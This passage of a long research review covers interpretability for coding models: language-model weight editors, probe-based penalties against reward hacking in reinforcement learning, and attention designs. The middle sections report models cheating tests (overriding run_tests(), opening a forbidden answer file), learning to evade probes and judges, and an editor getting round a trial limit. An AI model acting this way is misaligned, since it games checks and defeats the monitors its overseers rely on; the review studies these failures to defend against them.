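| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.187 | 0.181 | 0.000 |

No editor came close to a gradient-based fix when repairing a language model. But the scores are lower bounds, because runs that the software flags for possible cheating score zero until a person reviews them, and nobody has reviewed any yet. The software flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs. Some repairs may also be impossible under the rules, because the reference solutions for half of the 42 tasks rely on access that the editors don't have, such as access to gradients.

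Marasini and colleagues mix difficult edits that can succeed with impossible ones, which require knowledge the model never had. The three Claude models did no better than guessing at telling them apart. An editor that can't tell a blocked skill from a missing one will spend as long on a Gemma model as on a Qwen model, even when only one of them has the skill. On a coding model, it might try to unlock knowledge of a library that the model has never seen.

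### Matching fine-tuning with sixteen examples

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) compares weight edits by four frontier models with ordinary training. The models received 16 examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite or adding seven to a number. They then had to edit Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it could do the task without examples in the prompt. Qwen scored almost zero before editing. None of the six tasks involved code.

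The table gives the average accuracy and the median number of weights changed. Some editing runs ended without a finished edit, so one column covers only finished runs and another covers every run as the editor left it.

| Method | Finished runs | All runs | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 89.3% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4.4 million |
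| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 545,664 |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 87.9% | 22 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.5% | 86.5% | 494 million |

The editors had an advantage because they had prior knowledge of the tasks and often wrote extra examples. When Skianis and Likas limited Astra to the original 16 examples, its accuracy fell to 81.0%, below the 86.5–88.2% of the gradient-based methods. The edits also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rephrased the task as a question and answer, Fable's edits scored 13%, compared with 48% for a small gradient-based update and 89% for examples in the prompt. Editors with advance information about several wordings did much better on them but somewhat worse on the original.

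Unlike the changes made by most fine-tuning, the edits were often readable. Examples in a prompt shift the model's activations in a fairly constant direction, which researchers call a task vector. In 89 of 138 runs, the editor's main strategy was to write that vector into the weights. In the smallest edits, the editor repurposed a few nearly inactive neurons to fire at the end of a correctly formatted prompt and add the vector there. Skianis and Likas separated this readable part from the rest of the edit in 47 runs, and in 37 of them the readable part alone kept at least 90% of the accuracy. They conclude that weight-space programming adds legibility but does not improve accuracy.

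Legibility could be useful in a coding model, where a developer might want to inspect an edit before shipping it. Small edits were also safer. None of the 44 edits to fewer than 100,000 weights made the model more than 5% worse at predicting ordinary text (measured by perplexity), but 5 of the 14 edits to more than 10 million weights did.

### Understanding or trial and error

Astra may have repaired Qwen because it understood the fault, or because it had enough attempts to stumble on a change that worked. Running the model to check an idea is consistent with either explanation, since human researchers do that too. If Astra succeeded because its diagnosis was right, weakening the direction it chose should stop far more loops than weakening other directions of the same size. If it succeeded through trial and error, many edits should work about as well, and 50 rounds of practice were enough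 to find one.

The gain on IFEval and the failure on Gemma, which had no loop to remove, both suggest that the diagnosis was real. However, the published accounts include no comparison with random directions in the same layers. Loops may be fragile enough for many disturbances to break them, as Pyke's result with other sampling settings suggests. Tahimic and Cheng likewise repaired some wrong programs just by removing an unrelated feature. Most of the MIT conditions were also run only once, as Goworek and colleagues note, so nobody knows how often a second session would find the same fix.

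WeightBench includes four tasks on reasoning loops. With trial and error restricted, Opus scored above zero on three of them, Sonnet on one, and the other models that attempted them on none. This suggests that successful editing depends a good deal on feedback, although Astra, the editor in the MIT experiment, was not tested.

Limits on feedback can also be hard to enforce. Skianis and Likas allowed 50 runs of the edited model, but Gemini got around the limit by rebuilding the model in its own code and testing candidate edits there.

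Simple scripts sometimes edit weights as well as a language model does. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026), a language-model editor chose effective repairs for planted faults, but fixed and scripted methods performed comparably under several conditions. Skianis and Likas's script for writing a task vector did worse than their language-model editors, averaging 59% because it failed on translation and arithmetic. When a vector didn't work, the editors searched for an alternative, guided by an idea of what the model was doing.

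Even a tight budget doesn't guarantee that the editor understands the model deeply. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) allowed 20 test runs, 30 readings of the weights and 8 edits for each change to an image classifier, then scored the result on images the editor had never seen. Ordinary classifiers were already easy to edit in four of nine settings. But Opus mostly changed only the last layer, along the difference between the average features of the images to change and those to leave alone, a method simple enough to write as a short formula. Ropinski and Kranz then rehearsed such edits while training new classifiers, and Astra's score on the hardest kind of correction rose from 0.46 to 0.79. Developers could perhaps use the same kind of training to make coding models easier to edit, though nobody seems to have tried.

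Nanda, cited by Goworek and colleagues, thinks Astra is surprisingly good at old-fashioned interpretability research and is doing nothing "spooky". Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that the ability probably comes from training on earlier experiments by people. Skianis and Likas's editors fit this description, since they used the terms "task vector" or "function vector" unprompted in 95 of 138 runs. Applying a known method to a new model can still count as understanding under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, provided the editor can predict what its change will do. Astra seems to have based its repair on a plausible diagnosis that it confirmed by experiment, but there is still no evidence that it needed the diagnosis to make the repair. Researchers could look for some of that evidence now in the logs, code and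 edited networks that the MIT team has published, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*.

### From maths to code

The nearest result on code comes from a method with no language model as editor. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, makes a reasoning model stop sooner when it starts to repeat itself. The method records activations from eight practice attempts at maths problems and finds a direction d that marks the repetitive stretches but is at right angles to the average activations of normal reasoning. It then edits w, the row of the output matrix that scores the marker for the end of reasoning:

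w′ = w + γd.

Here γ sets the strength. This example leaves out an adjustment for how much the activations vary. If normal reasoning lies along (0, 1) and repetitive stretches average (2, 3), removing the shared part leaves (2, 0), which scales to a unit vector d of (1, 0). With γ = 1.5, the marker's score rises by 3 in a typical repetitive stretch and doesn't change at (0, 4), which lies along the normal direction.

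After Yao applied one such edit to DeepSeek-R1-0528-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, the model scored 84.2% on HumanEval with a budget of about 1,000 tokens, 14.6 points more than a baseline that cuts the reasoning short and reserves 512 tokens for the answer. But only three of five sets of practice attempts produced an edit that passed the method's own checks, and those three averaged 75.4%, about six points above the baseline. The small budget also makes stopping early unusually valuable. Even so, an edit built from maths problems also worked on programming, which makes sense if it only lets the model finish.

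*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) has rules under which this edit would not count as evidence of understanding. It instructs the editor to make "edits that come from understanding the network" and prohibits changes to the output layer, changes that only multiply a whole tensor (an array of weights) by a constant, and tricks that end the reasoning early regardless of the problem. A test on a coding model should have similar rules, or the editor may find another way to shorten answers without learning anything about code.

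The test would also need a fault that hides an existing skill. Comparing pass@1 with pass@100 is an easy way to find one. If a model almost never passes on the first attempt but usually succeeds within a hundred, it can write the program, but something often gets in the way. Problems it fails on all hundred attempts would serve as the cases that are probably impossible for it. Before making any change, the editor would have to sort the problems into these two groups, identify the components responsible and predict which unseen requests will fail.

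Comparison with a second editor would measure how much reading the weights helps. The second editor would get the same number of trial runs but could choose only among random edits of the same size, without seeing weights or activations. A script would also get the same number of trial runs. The other baselines would be better sampling settings, an instruction in the prompt and LoRA on the same practice problems. Hidden tests in more than one programming language would show how many programs each method repairs and how many it breaks.

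All of this would have to run many times from a fresh start, because one success doesn't show how often the editor fails. The total should also include the editor's own computation. Goworek and colleagues suspect that running a frontier model as an editor may take more computation than training a small network from scratch. In the time Astra took to repair Qwen, a developer could fine-tune a model of that size many times.

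## Internal signals as rewards when coding models are trained

Fine-tuning repairs many faults with little compute, but reinforcement learning on tests can cause reward hacking, because it rewards every program that passes, even one that cheats. Reward hacking looks like a good target for Goodfire's intentional design, since a probe on the model's activations might show whether a program passed by cheating, which the test result alone doesn't show.

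### Why tests reward cheating

Most experiments with internal signals as rewards use an algorithm called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, software scores them, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem. Fifteen are honest and fail, and one passes by tampering with the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 1/16, or about 0.06. The cheating attempt is 0.94 above average and each honest attempt is 0.06 below it, so the update pushes the model strongly towards cheating. If eight of the honest attempts had also passed, the average would be 9/16, and the cheating attempt would be 0.44 above it, the same as each of the eight honest solutions.

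Training can reinforce a way of cheating only after the model has tried it at least once, which is more likely if the model has been told about the flaw it could exploit. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) told four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights about flaws in a set of tests, either in the prompt or in earlier training documents. They then trained the models on those tests, and all four learned to cheat.

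### Adding a probe to the reward

The simplest way to use a probe is to subtract its score from the reward:

r = r_task − λ·p(h).

Here r_task is the reward from the tests, h stands for the model's activations during the attempt, p(h) is the probe's score for cheating, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a pass earns 1, cheating always passes, and honest work passes 40% of the time. The probe gives a score of 1 to 90% of cheats and, by mistake, to 10% of honest attempts, and a score of 0 to the rest. On average a cheat earns 1 − 0.9λ and an honest attempt earns 0.4 − 0.1λ. Honest work pays better when

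0.4 − 0.1λ > 1 − 0.9λ,

which means λ > 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. More generally, if honest work passes with probability s and the probe flags a share t of cheats and f of honest attempts, λ has to exceed (1 − s)/(t − f).

| Honest attempts that pass | Cheats flagged | Honest attempts flagged | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 10% | 0.75 |
| 70% | 90% | 10% | 0.375 |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.5 |
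| 40% | 10% | 10% | no value is enough |

In the second row, the problems are easier, which halves the necessary penalty. The last two rows show what happens if the model changes during training so that the probe misses more cheats. Raising λ can make up for some of this, but it also increases the penalty on honest attempts that the probe flags by mistake, and the model may learn to avoid the harmless habits that triggered those flags.

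Developers also have to decide how to use the score in training. They can treat it as a plain number, like a test result, so that training only makes low-scoring attempts more likely. They can instead backpropagate through the probe, so that training changes the activations directly. They can also run the probe on the activations of a frozen model as it reads the finished text, so that the model in training can lower its score only by writing something different.

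### A reward for claims that nobody can test cheaply

Goodfire published its first practical result, on hallucination, in February 2026. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights, on questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, first checked a set of Gemma's claims with web searches, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's verdicts.

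One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward is those scores multiplied by marks for clarity and substance. All the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini to do the checking would have cost about $344,000.

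Most of the advertised 58% reduction in hallucinations depends on keeping the probes running after training. The trained model by itself hallucinated 10% less. Inserting corrections as the model wrote its answer kept later sentences from building on mistakes, which contributed another 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. Goodfire's blog post on the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's hallucinations by 24.9 points. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the total. Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers, so a mistake it made consistently would count as a success in both places.

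The training did little harm elsewhere. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and the tenth, MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. None of the ten benchmarks measures coding ability. The trained model also made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer.

Prasad and colleagues chose to work on hallucination because checking facts takes a lot of resources, and they give code as an example of a task where checking takes few. Their method should therefore help a coding model most with qualities that tests don't measure. They mention making code less verbose as a possible next target, but haven't tried it.

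### Peeking at the answer

At Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues studied cheating in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model opened files and submitted expressions, as a coding agent might, but it didn't write programs. The prompt included a range that contained the target and an instruction not to open a separate file that held the exact number. A correct answer on the nth try earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, so opening the file could raise the model's reward by reducing the number of guesses it needed.

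The researchers derived a direction for cheating from activations, either by fitting a probe to the model's own permitted and forbidden file calls or by subtracting the average activation on honest solutions to software engineering tasks from the average on cheating ones. They scored each attempt by its highest value along that direction at any token and compared the score with those of the other 31 attempts at the same puzzle. They subtracted up to 0.4 from the reward for every standard deviation the score was above the group's average.

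Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising a random direction made no difference. Every version of the probe penalty nearly eliminated opening the file in about the same time, and the model ended up solving 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. Deleting all attempts that had opened the file, without applying a penalty, worked in only one of three runs.

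The models then tried chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, on which none of them had trained.

| Model | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training on Countdown | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a separate frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The transfer is impressive, because a narrow lesson about one file would not have helped with chess. The honest solving rate on Countdown is less impressive, because the target was always the lowest number in the range, and a model that noticed this no longer had to guess. Fel and colleagues count using this pattern as an honest solution, since it breaks no instruction. But the pattern gave the model an easy alternative to cheating, which most programming problems don't offer.

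Their baselines also lack the most obvious one, a fixed penalty for opening the file. The training software can detect every file the model opens, so it could apply this penalty without a probe. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a probe penalty works but not that looking inside the model was necessary.

The tested models were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, according to *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth's TIME report on the paper. Thomas Fel expects larger models to have cleaner internal representations, which would make the method work better. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told TIME that "this could be a breakthrough", though its use will depend partly on whether the gains justify the work of identifying the right patterns. TIME discloses that its owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which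 has invested in Goodfire.

### Replacing the tests on LeetCode

The best evidence from actual programming uses LeetCode, a collection of job-interview coding problems. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark by Wong, Engels, Nanda and co-authors, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems. The environment checked each program by calling `run_tests()`, a function the prompt mentioned by name. If the model's program defined its own `run_tests()`, that version replaced the real one.

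Nothing in the prompt suggested cheating, and before training the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It found the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, 79% of its answers passed only the tests it had written itself, and another 14% were correct but still replaced the tests.

The researchers compared several monitors, which label each attempt as honest or cheating. With perfect labels, penalizing flagged attempts kept cheating at about 0%, and screening, which leaves those attempts out of the update, kept it at 0.9%. Unexpectedly, both models then wrote better code than one trained in an environment without the flaw. So a good enough monitor can suppress this cheat without making the model's code worse.

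None of the three runs that used a linear probe as a penalty learned to cheat, even though the probe classified only about 80% of attempts correctly during training. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and erred at random, one run in three cheated. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect early signs of cheating as well as the act. Their language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was only about 50% accurate during training, but its mistakes were mostly false alarms. It caught roughly 85–95% of the cheats and still gave some protection as a penalty.

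Less accurate monitors did more damage to coding ability. The correlation between monitor accuracy and final performance was 0.83 with screening and 0.75 with penalties. The model learned noticeably less when the judge was used for either purpose. A penalty applies to the whole program rather than to specific lines, so a false alarm can discourage good code.

Inoculation prompting gave modest protection that varied widely between runs. With three runs of each kind, one unusual run could change most of these conclusions.

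### Ten runs of each

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the work with ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps. They also made the monitors more realistic. The probe in the earlier benchmark was trained on honest and cheating answers from the same environment. They trained the new probe on other datasets, because a developer often won't know in advance what the cheat will look like. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a model nearly 60 times the size of the one being trained.

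The results were much worse, and most runs still learned to cheat when given an ordinary penalty from either monitor. During training, the model learned to exploit weaknesses in both kinds of monitor. The models trained with the judge ended up slightly better at coding than before training, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random mistakes, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A real monitor tends to miss the same kind of program every time, which gives the model a pattern to learn that random mistakes don't.

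The reward arithmetic explains why even a moderately accurate monitor can work if it stays accurate. In this environment a program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing, and a flag cost 3. Against a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that passes 35% of the time earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Wong and colleagues restored much of the probe's effect by retraining it on answers from three earlier runs that had learned to cheat. The retrained probe suppressed cheating in repeats of those three runs and in seven other runs. This is consistent with the earlier benchmark, where the successful probe had also been trained on the actual cheat. Relying on examples of the cheat limits the method's usefulness, because a developer who already has them can usually repair the tests.

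More capable judges also worked better during training, although all four that Wong and colleagues tried had scored about the same beforehand. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason first improved Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 worse.

### Penalties, screening and easier problems

In the earlier benchmark, penalties stopped cheating more reliably than screening. Across all monitors, cheating emerged in four screening runs and one penalty run. Even with perfect labels, screening stops cheats from being rewarded but does not discourage cheating, and habits that go with it, such as defining a test function alongside a correct answer, can still spread. However, at the same monitor accuracy, screening reduced coding ability by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did.

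Wong and colleagues explain the choice as a matter of how much of the reward comes from the monitor. They measured this over the first 20 training steps as

dominance = average of |r_monitor| / (|r_format| + |r_correct|),

where r_format is the reward for code that compiles and r_correct the reward for code that passes. When an average penalty of 0.3 accompanies other rewards that total 1.5, for example, dominance is 0.2. Runs with higher dominance cheated less often (a correlation of −0.65), but their activations moved further in the direction that lowers the probe's score (−0.24). At the strongest setting, where the penalty grew with the probe's score and counted double, 40% of runs collapsed and the model all but stopped writing correct programs.

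Screening with a probe caused no such movement in the activations, so Wong and colleagues recommend screening over penalties when the monitor is a probe. In some runs, the model still cheated by exploiting mistakes the probe had made from the start. When the monitor was a judge, screening had no advantage. The two studies conflict less than their recommendations suggest, because the first counted how often models cheated and the second also examined how training affected the monitor.

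Training on easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. The researchers made three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems. Every unmonitored run cheated on the hardest set, compared with 60% on the easiest, where cheating also appeared about 70 steps later on average. Even among the runs that cheated, those trained on easier problems ended about four percentage points better at coding. Easier problems may reduce cheating because, as in the example with 16 attempts, a lucky cheat stands out less when more honest attempts pass.

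Wong and colleagues then combined a more sensitive threshold and easier problems with either screening (for the probe) or a stronger judge. They tested these combinations on two tasks outside coding. The table shows the change in the cheating rate, in percentage points, compared with no monitor.

| Task | What counted as cheating | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Agreeing with a patient's wrong guess | −22.4 | −23.2 |
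| Short biographies | Inventing facts to add detail | −9.0 | −86.2 |

On the biography task, which is close to the one Goodfire used, the probe caught only about 30% of the fabrications that appeared during training. Prasad and colleagues had far more specific probes, trained on Gemma's own checked claims. A strong judge that only read the output matched or beat the probe on both tasks. The judge costs much more to run, so a probe could still be the better choice for a developer with a fixed budget, but these results don't compare the two at equal cost.

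### When the cheat is in plain sight

A linear probe adds little when cheating can be detected from the output alone. In a small arithmetic experiment, the model learned to cheat by copying a number from the prompt. A probe recognised nearly every case, but a simple comparison of the answer with the prompt made no mistakes and needed no training data.

The same objection applies to most of the experiments on cheating. A text search can find a program that defines `run_tests()`, and running the original tests separately shows whether the program works. A log of file accesses shows whether a model opened a forbidden file. Researchers choose cheats like these because they need exact labels to score the monitors, but this means the simplest monitor is nearly always a few lines of ordinary code.

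A probe could be more useful against cheats that nobody foresaw, provided that different cheats look alike inside the model. The evidence that they do is mixed. The direction that Fel and colleagues derived from software tasks also worked on a puzzle about files, and the penalty then carried over to chess. But in Wong and colleagues' study, the probe trained on other datasets mostly failed.

### Whether training defeats the probe

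The main objection to training on an internal signal is that the model may learn to defeat it. The signal would then no longer work as a reward or as a check on the finished model. Some AI safety researchers call the practice "the most forbidden technique". Nanda, who defends studying it in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, considers the loss of an independent check the strongest concern.

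Fel and colleagues ran the untrained model's recorded attempts at Countdown through the trained models and tested whether the original probe could still recognise forbidden calls. Before training, the probe's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 98%. After 150 updates, it was 57%, close to guessing, where they had backpropagated through the probe, and 87–90% where the probe's score was used only in the reward. A new linear probe reached at least 97% in every case.

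They found the same pattern when they trained two chat models with 7 and 8 billion weights to give fewer harmful answers. Backpropagating through the probe cut its ranking score (AUROC) from 0.87 to about 0.6 within 50 updates. In one longer run the score fell to 0.30, meaning the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Using the same probe as an ordinary reward left the score at 0.84–0.86. Taking the reward score from a frozen model gave similar protection, but it couldn't keep the answers from getting worse. After long training, the models wrote moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were unhelpful.

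Goodfire concluded from its work on hallucination that changing a model's behaviour during training is "far easier than changing representations". The LeetCode results contradict this as a general rule. The activations shifted even though Wong and colleagues never backpropagated through the probe. When they ran the same answers through the model from before and after training, the probe's scores were 0.24 lower on average for the trained model, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the probe trained on the actual cheat, scores were 0.32 lower in new runs, even though the model wasn't cheating. A probe can therefore stop being useful as a monitor even when it works as a reward.

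In the runs with the original probe, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe had never recognised, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become common. A better probe at the start might have prevented both the cheating and the shift.

Nanda answers the objection with the same argument his post makes for blocking a direction. If an honest route exists, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than that route is to learn. The two sets of experiments fit this account. Countdown had an easy honest solution, and the probe kept working fairly well when its score was used only as a reward. On the standard LeetCode problems, which the untrained model solved only a fifth of the time, the model both cheated and drifted. The experiments also differ in the model, the probe and the length of training, so they can't prove the point. The result on easier problems is stronger evidence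 because only the difficulty changed, but it is about how often models cheat, not how well the probe keeps working.

Fel and colleagues' theory leads to a similar conclusion. They analysed a two-layer linear network that predicts an answer from some legitimate inputs and one unwanted input. They blocked the directions that carried the unwanted input and let training continue. At first, the network relearns to use that input through other directions at a rate of roughly

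‖Pw‖ · β,

where ‖Pw‖ is the strength of the network's remaining connection to its output and β is how much the unwanted input adds to the best possible prediction. With ‖Pw‖ = 1 and β = 0.5, the use of the unwanted input begins to grow at a rate of 0.5. If the legitimate inputs already predict the answer completely, β is zero and training has no reason to bring the unwanted one back. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning also blocks directions during training, so the formula suggests when it should hold. A large model trained with a probe penalty is much more complicated, but the pressure to get around the penalty should likewise depend on what cheating still adds.

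Fitting a new probe only partly answers the objection. It needs labelled examples of the behaviour, which a developer has for a known cheat but not for one that first appears during training. Fel and colleagues also tested their new probes on attempts by the untrained model, which shows that the trained model can still represent the old cheat in a readable way but is weaker evidence about any new one. Nanda is wary of retraining the probe repeatedly because each new version pushes the model to become unreadable by any probe of that kind.

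A commenter on Nanda's post worries that if a method seems to cure reward hacking, an AI company will probably use it without setting aside a detector that training hasn't affected. Nanda replies that other researchers could test for concealment, and that interpretability includes many tools, some of which may still work when linear probes fail. He also doubts that any of them is reliable enough yet to serve as the final check. In another reply, he points out that companies have already used reward models in training, that these are essentially probes on a language model's last layer, and that they don't seem to have seriously harmed interpretability. He adds that nobody knows how easily training breaks a probe, and that he would rather find out by experiment.

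Some researchers prefer to keep the signal out of training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) steer Qwen3.5-27B away from cheating while it works on coding tasks, but only when its activations cross a threshold. The model therefore cannot adapt to the probe during training.

Developers can check whether a coding model has learned to cheat without relying on its activations. They can keep some tests out of training and run them where the model's program can't alter them. This check works even if every probe has failed. The objection is more serious for faults that tests can't catch, such as code that works but ignores what the user wanted. A reward based on activations would also be most valuable for those faults.

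## Whether findings have changed how models are built and debugged

Nearly all the coding experiments so far used open models in research settings, so they don't show whether any widely used model is better because someone understood one of its mechanisms. The best candidates for such an improvement are two discoveries about attention that influenced later architectures, and some debugging at Anthropic. These cases concern language models in general, including those that write code.

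### From induction heads to recurrent layers

Induction heads, which Potts credits with improving state space models, repeat patterns from earlier in the text. If a file already contains `parser.add_argument` and the model has just written `parser.`, an induction head raises the probability that `add_argument` comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traced this behaviour to pairs of heads in different layers and argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

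The finding was useful to researchers who wanted a cheaper replacement for attention. Attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the cost of processing a text grows with the square of its length. A state space model instead carries forward a state h of fixed size and updates it with each new input u:

new h = Ah + Bu.

These models handled long inputs with little computation but were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why, using two small tasks based on the work on induction heads. In one, the model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. In the other, the model saw pairs such as `a 2 c 4 b 3`, then `a` again, and had to answer `2`. Attention again scored 100%, while the state space models scored 86% and 78%. Guessing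 would score 25% on this task.

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models couldn't reliably recall what followed a particular token or compare tokens far apart. They designed a layer, H3, to do both. One part of its state holds the previous few tokens, and a multiplication stores `2` in long-term memory only if `a` came just before it. A second multiplication outputs the `2` when `a` appears again. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

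The next table shows how well this carried over to ordinary web text, measured by the perplexity of models with about 125 million weights. Lower perplexity means better text prediction. A standard transformer scored 20.6.

| Layer | Used throughout | With two attention layers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (older design) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap when it was used throughout the model. But when the model included two attention layers, the older design did almost as well as H3, even though it had failed the induction task. The attention layers presumably supplied the ability it lacked. This matters because several later models also mix the two kinds of layer.

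In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) used induction and a copying task to find a further weakness. The matrices A and B in earlier models were the same for every token, so the model couldn't keep some tokens and ignore others. Suppose the state is one number, A and B are both 0.5, and the inputs are an important 8 followed by two filler 2s. The state goes from 4 to 3 to 2.5, and the 8 is lost. If the model can set A to 0 and B to 1 for the important token, then A to 1 and B to 0 for the fillers, the state stays at 8. Mamba adjusts A and B for each token in this way. Gu and Dao report that it generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size, and that a version with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice as large.

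Released models use a descendant called Gated DeltaNet. It keeps a small matrix as a memory and, for each token's key and value, stores only the difference between the value and what the memory already returns for that key. This is close to the ROME weight edit, but applied to a temporary memory at every token. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, the memory in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models is a 128-by-128 matrix however long the text gets. Only a quarter of the layers use full attention. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that this kind of hybrid beat a full-attention model on 8 of 9 selected benchmarks, but notes that the comparison doesn't show which component was responsible.

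Qwen3-Coder-Next also uses hybrid attention, so a design influenced by research on induction heads has reached a released coding model. However, *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* names "the ability to scale agentic training" as the central advance.

### Attention with nowhere to go

An attention head's weights have to add up to one, so even when nothing in the text is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. In many models it goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink.

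Sinks explain why a model's output deteriorates if, to save memory while generating a very long text, its cache keeps only the most recent tokens. The cache stores the keys and values that attention reads, and once the first token drops out, the heads lose their sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) describes StreamingLLM, which avoids this by keeping the first few tokens as well as the recent ones. In one of the paper's tests, the cache held 1,024 tokens, about 1% of what a model would otherwise store after 100,000 tokens. A coding agent would still lose access to any function defined outside the cache, since the method keeps generation stable without extending the context the model can use.

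If heads only need somewhere to put unused attention, a model trained with one token for that purpose should need no other. To test this, the researchers trained two models with 160 million weights, one of them with such a token. The model trained with the token stayed stable using it alone, while the ordinary model needed several tokens.

Another remedy changes the formula. If xᵢ is a head's score for token i, ordinary attention gives the token the weight e^xᵢ / Σ e^xⱼ. In 2023 the engineer Evan Miller proposed adding one to the denominator:

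weightᵢ = e^xᵢ / (1 + Σ e^xⱼ).

If three tokens all score −3, ordinary attention gives each a third. With the extra 1 in the denominator, each gets about 4%, and the head contributes little. OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, learn the extra term for each head during training. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller and the streaming paper. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) says that the change reportedly made training more stable, but gives no figure for the gain. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still shows sinks in some layers, and suggests that the model continues to use very large activations at the first token.

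The best measurements come from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, mostly the work of the Qwen team. They multiplied each head's output Y by a gate that the model computes from the current token's activations X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An output of (4, −2) with a gate of (0.1, 0.5) becomes (0.4, −1). A head with nothing to add can close its gate, and the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

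In models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate raised the HumanEval score from 34.15% to 37.80%. That is six more problems out of 164, which could be luck. But the gated model also solved one, six and seven more problems in three other comparisons with the same learning rate. Qiu and colleagues narrowed other layers so that each pair of models had the same number of weights. The gate also let them use learning rates at which the ordinary models trained badly or not at all, and it slowed the models by less than 2%.

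The largest gain was on long inputs. On RULER, a benchmark of tasks that require information from long texts, the two models were nearly equal at 32,000 tokens (79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without). After the researchers extended both models' context windows to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. RULER is not a coding benchmark, but coding agents often read inputs of that length. *What Broke & Why* reports that the full-attention layers in Qwen3.5 have this gate.

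### Whether trial and error would have been enough

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 designs, found the one that worked best and then studied why. They didn't start from attention sinks. Gates had been common in neural networks since the 1990s, so a team with enough computing power would probably have tried one here eventually.

Their analysis also lets us check how much of the gain came from removing the sink. The table shows variants of a larger model with 15 billion weights.

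| Variant | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
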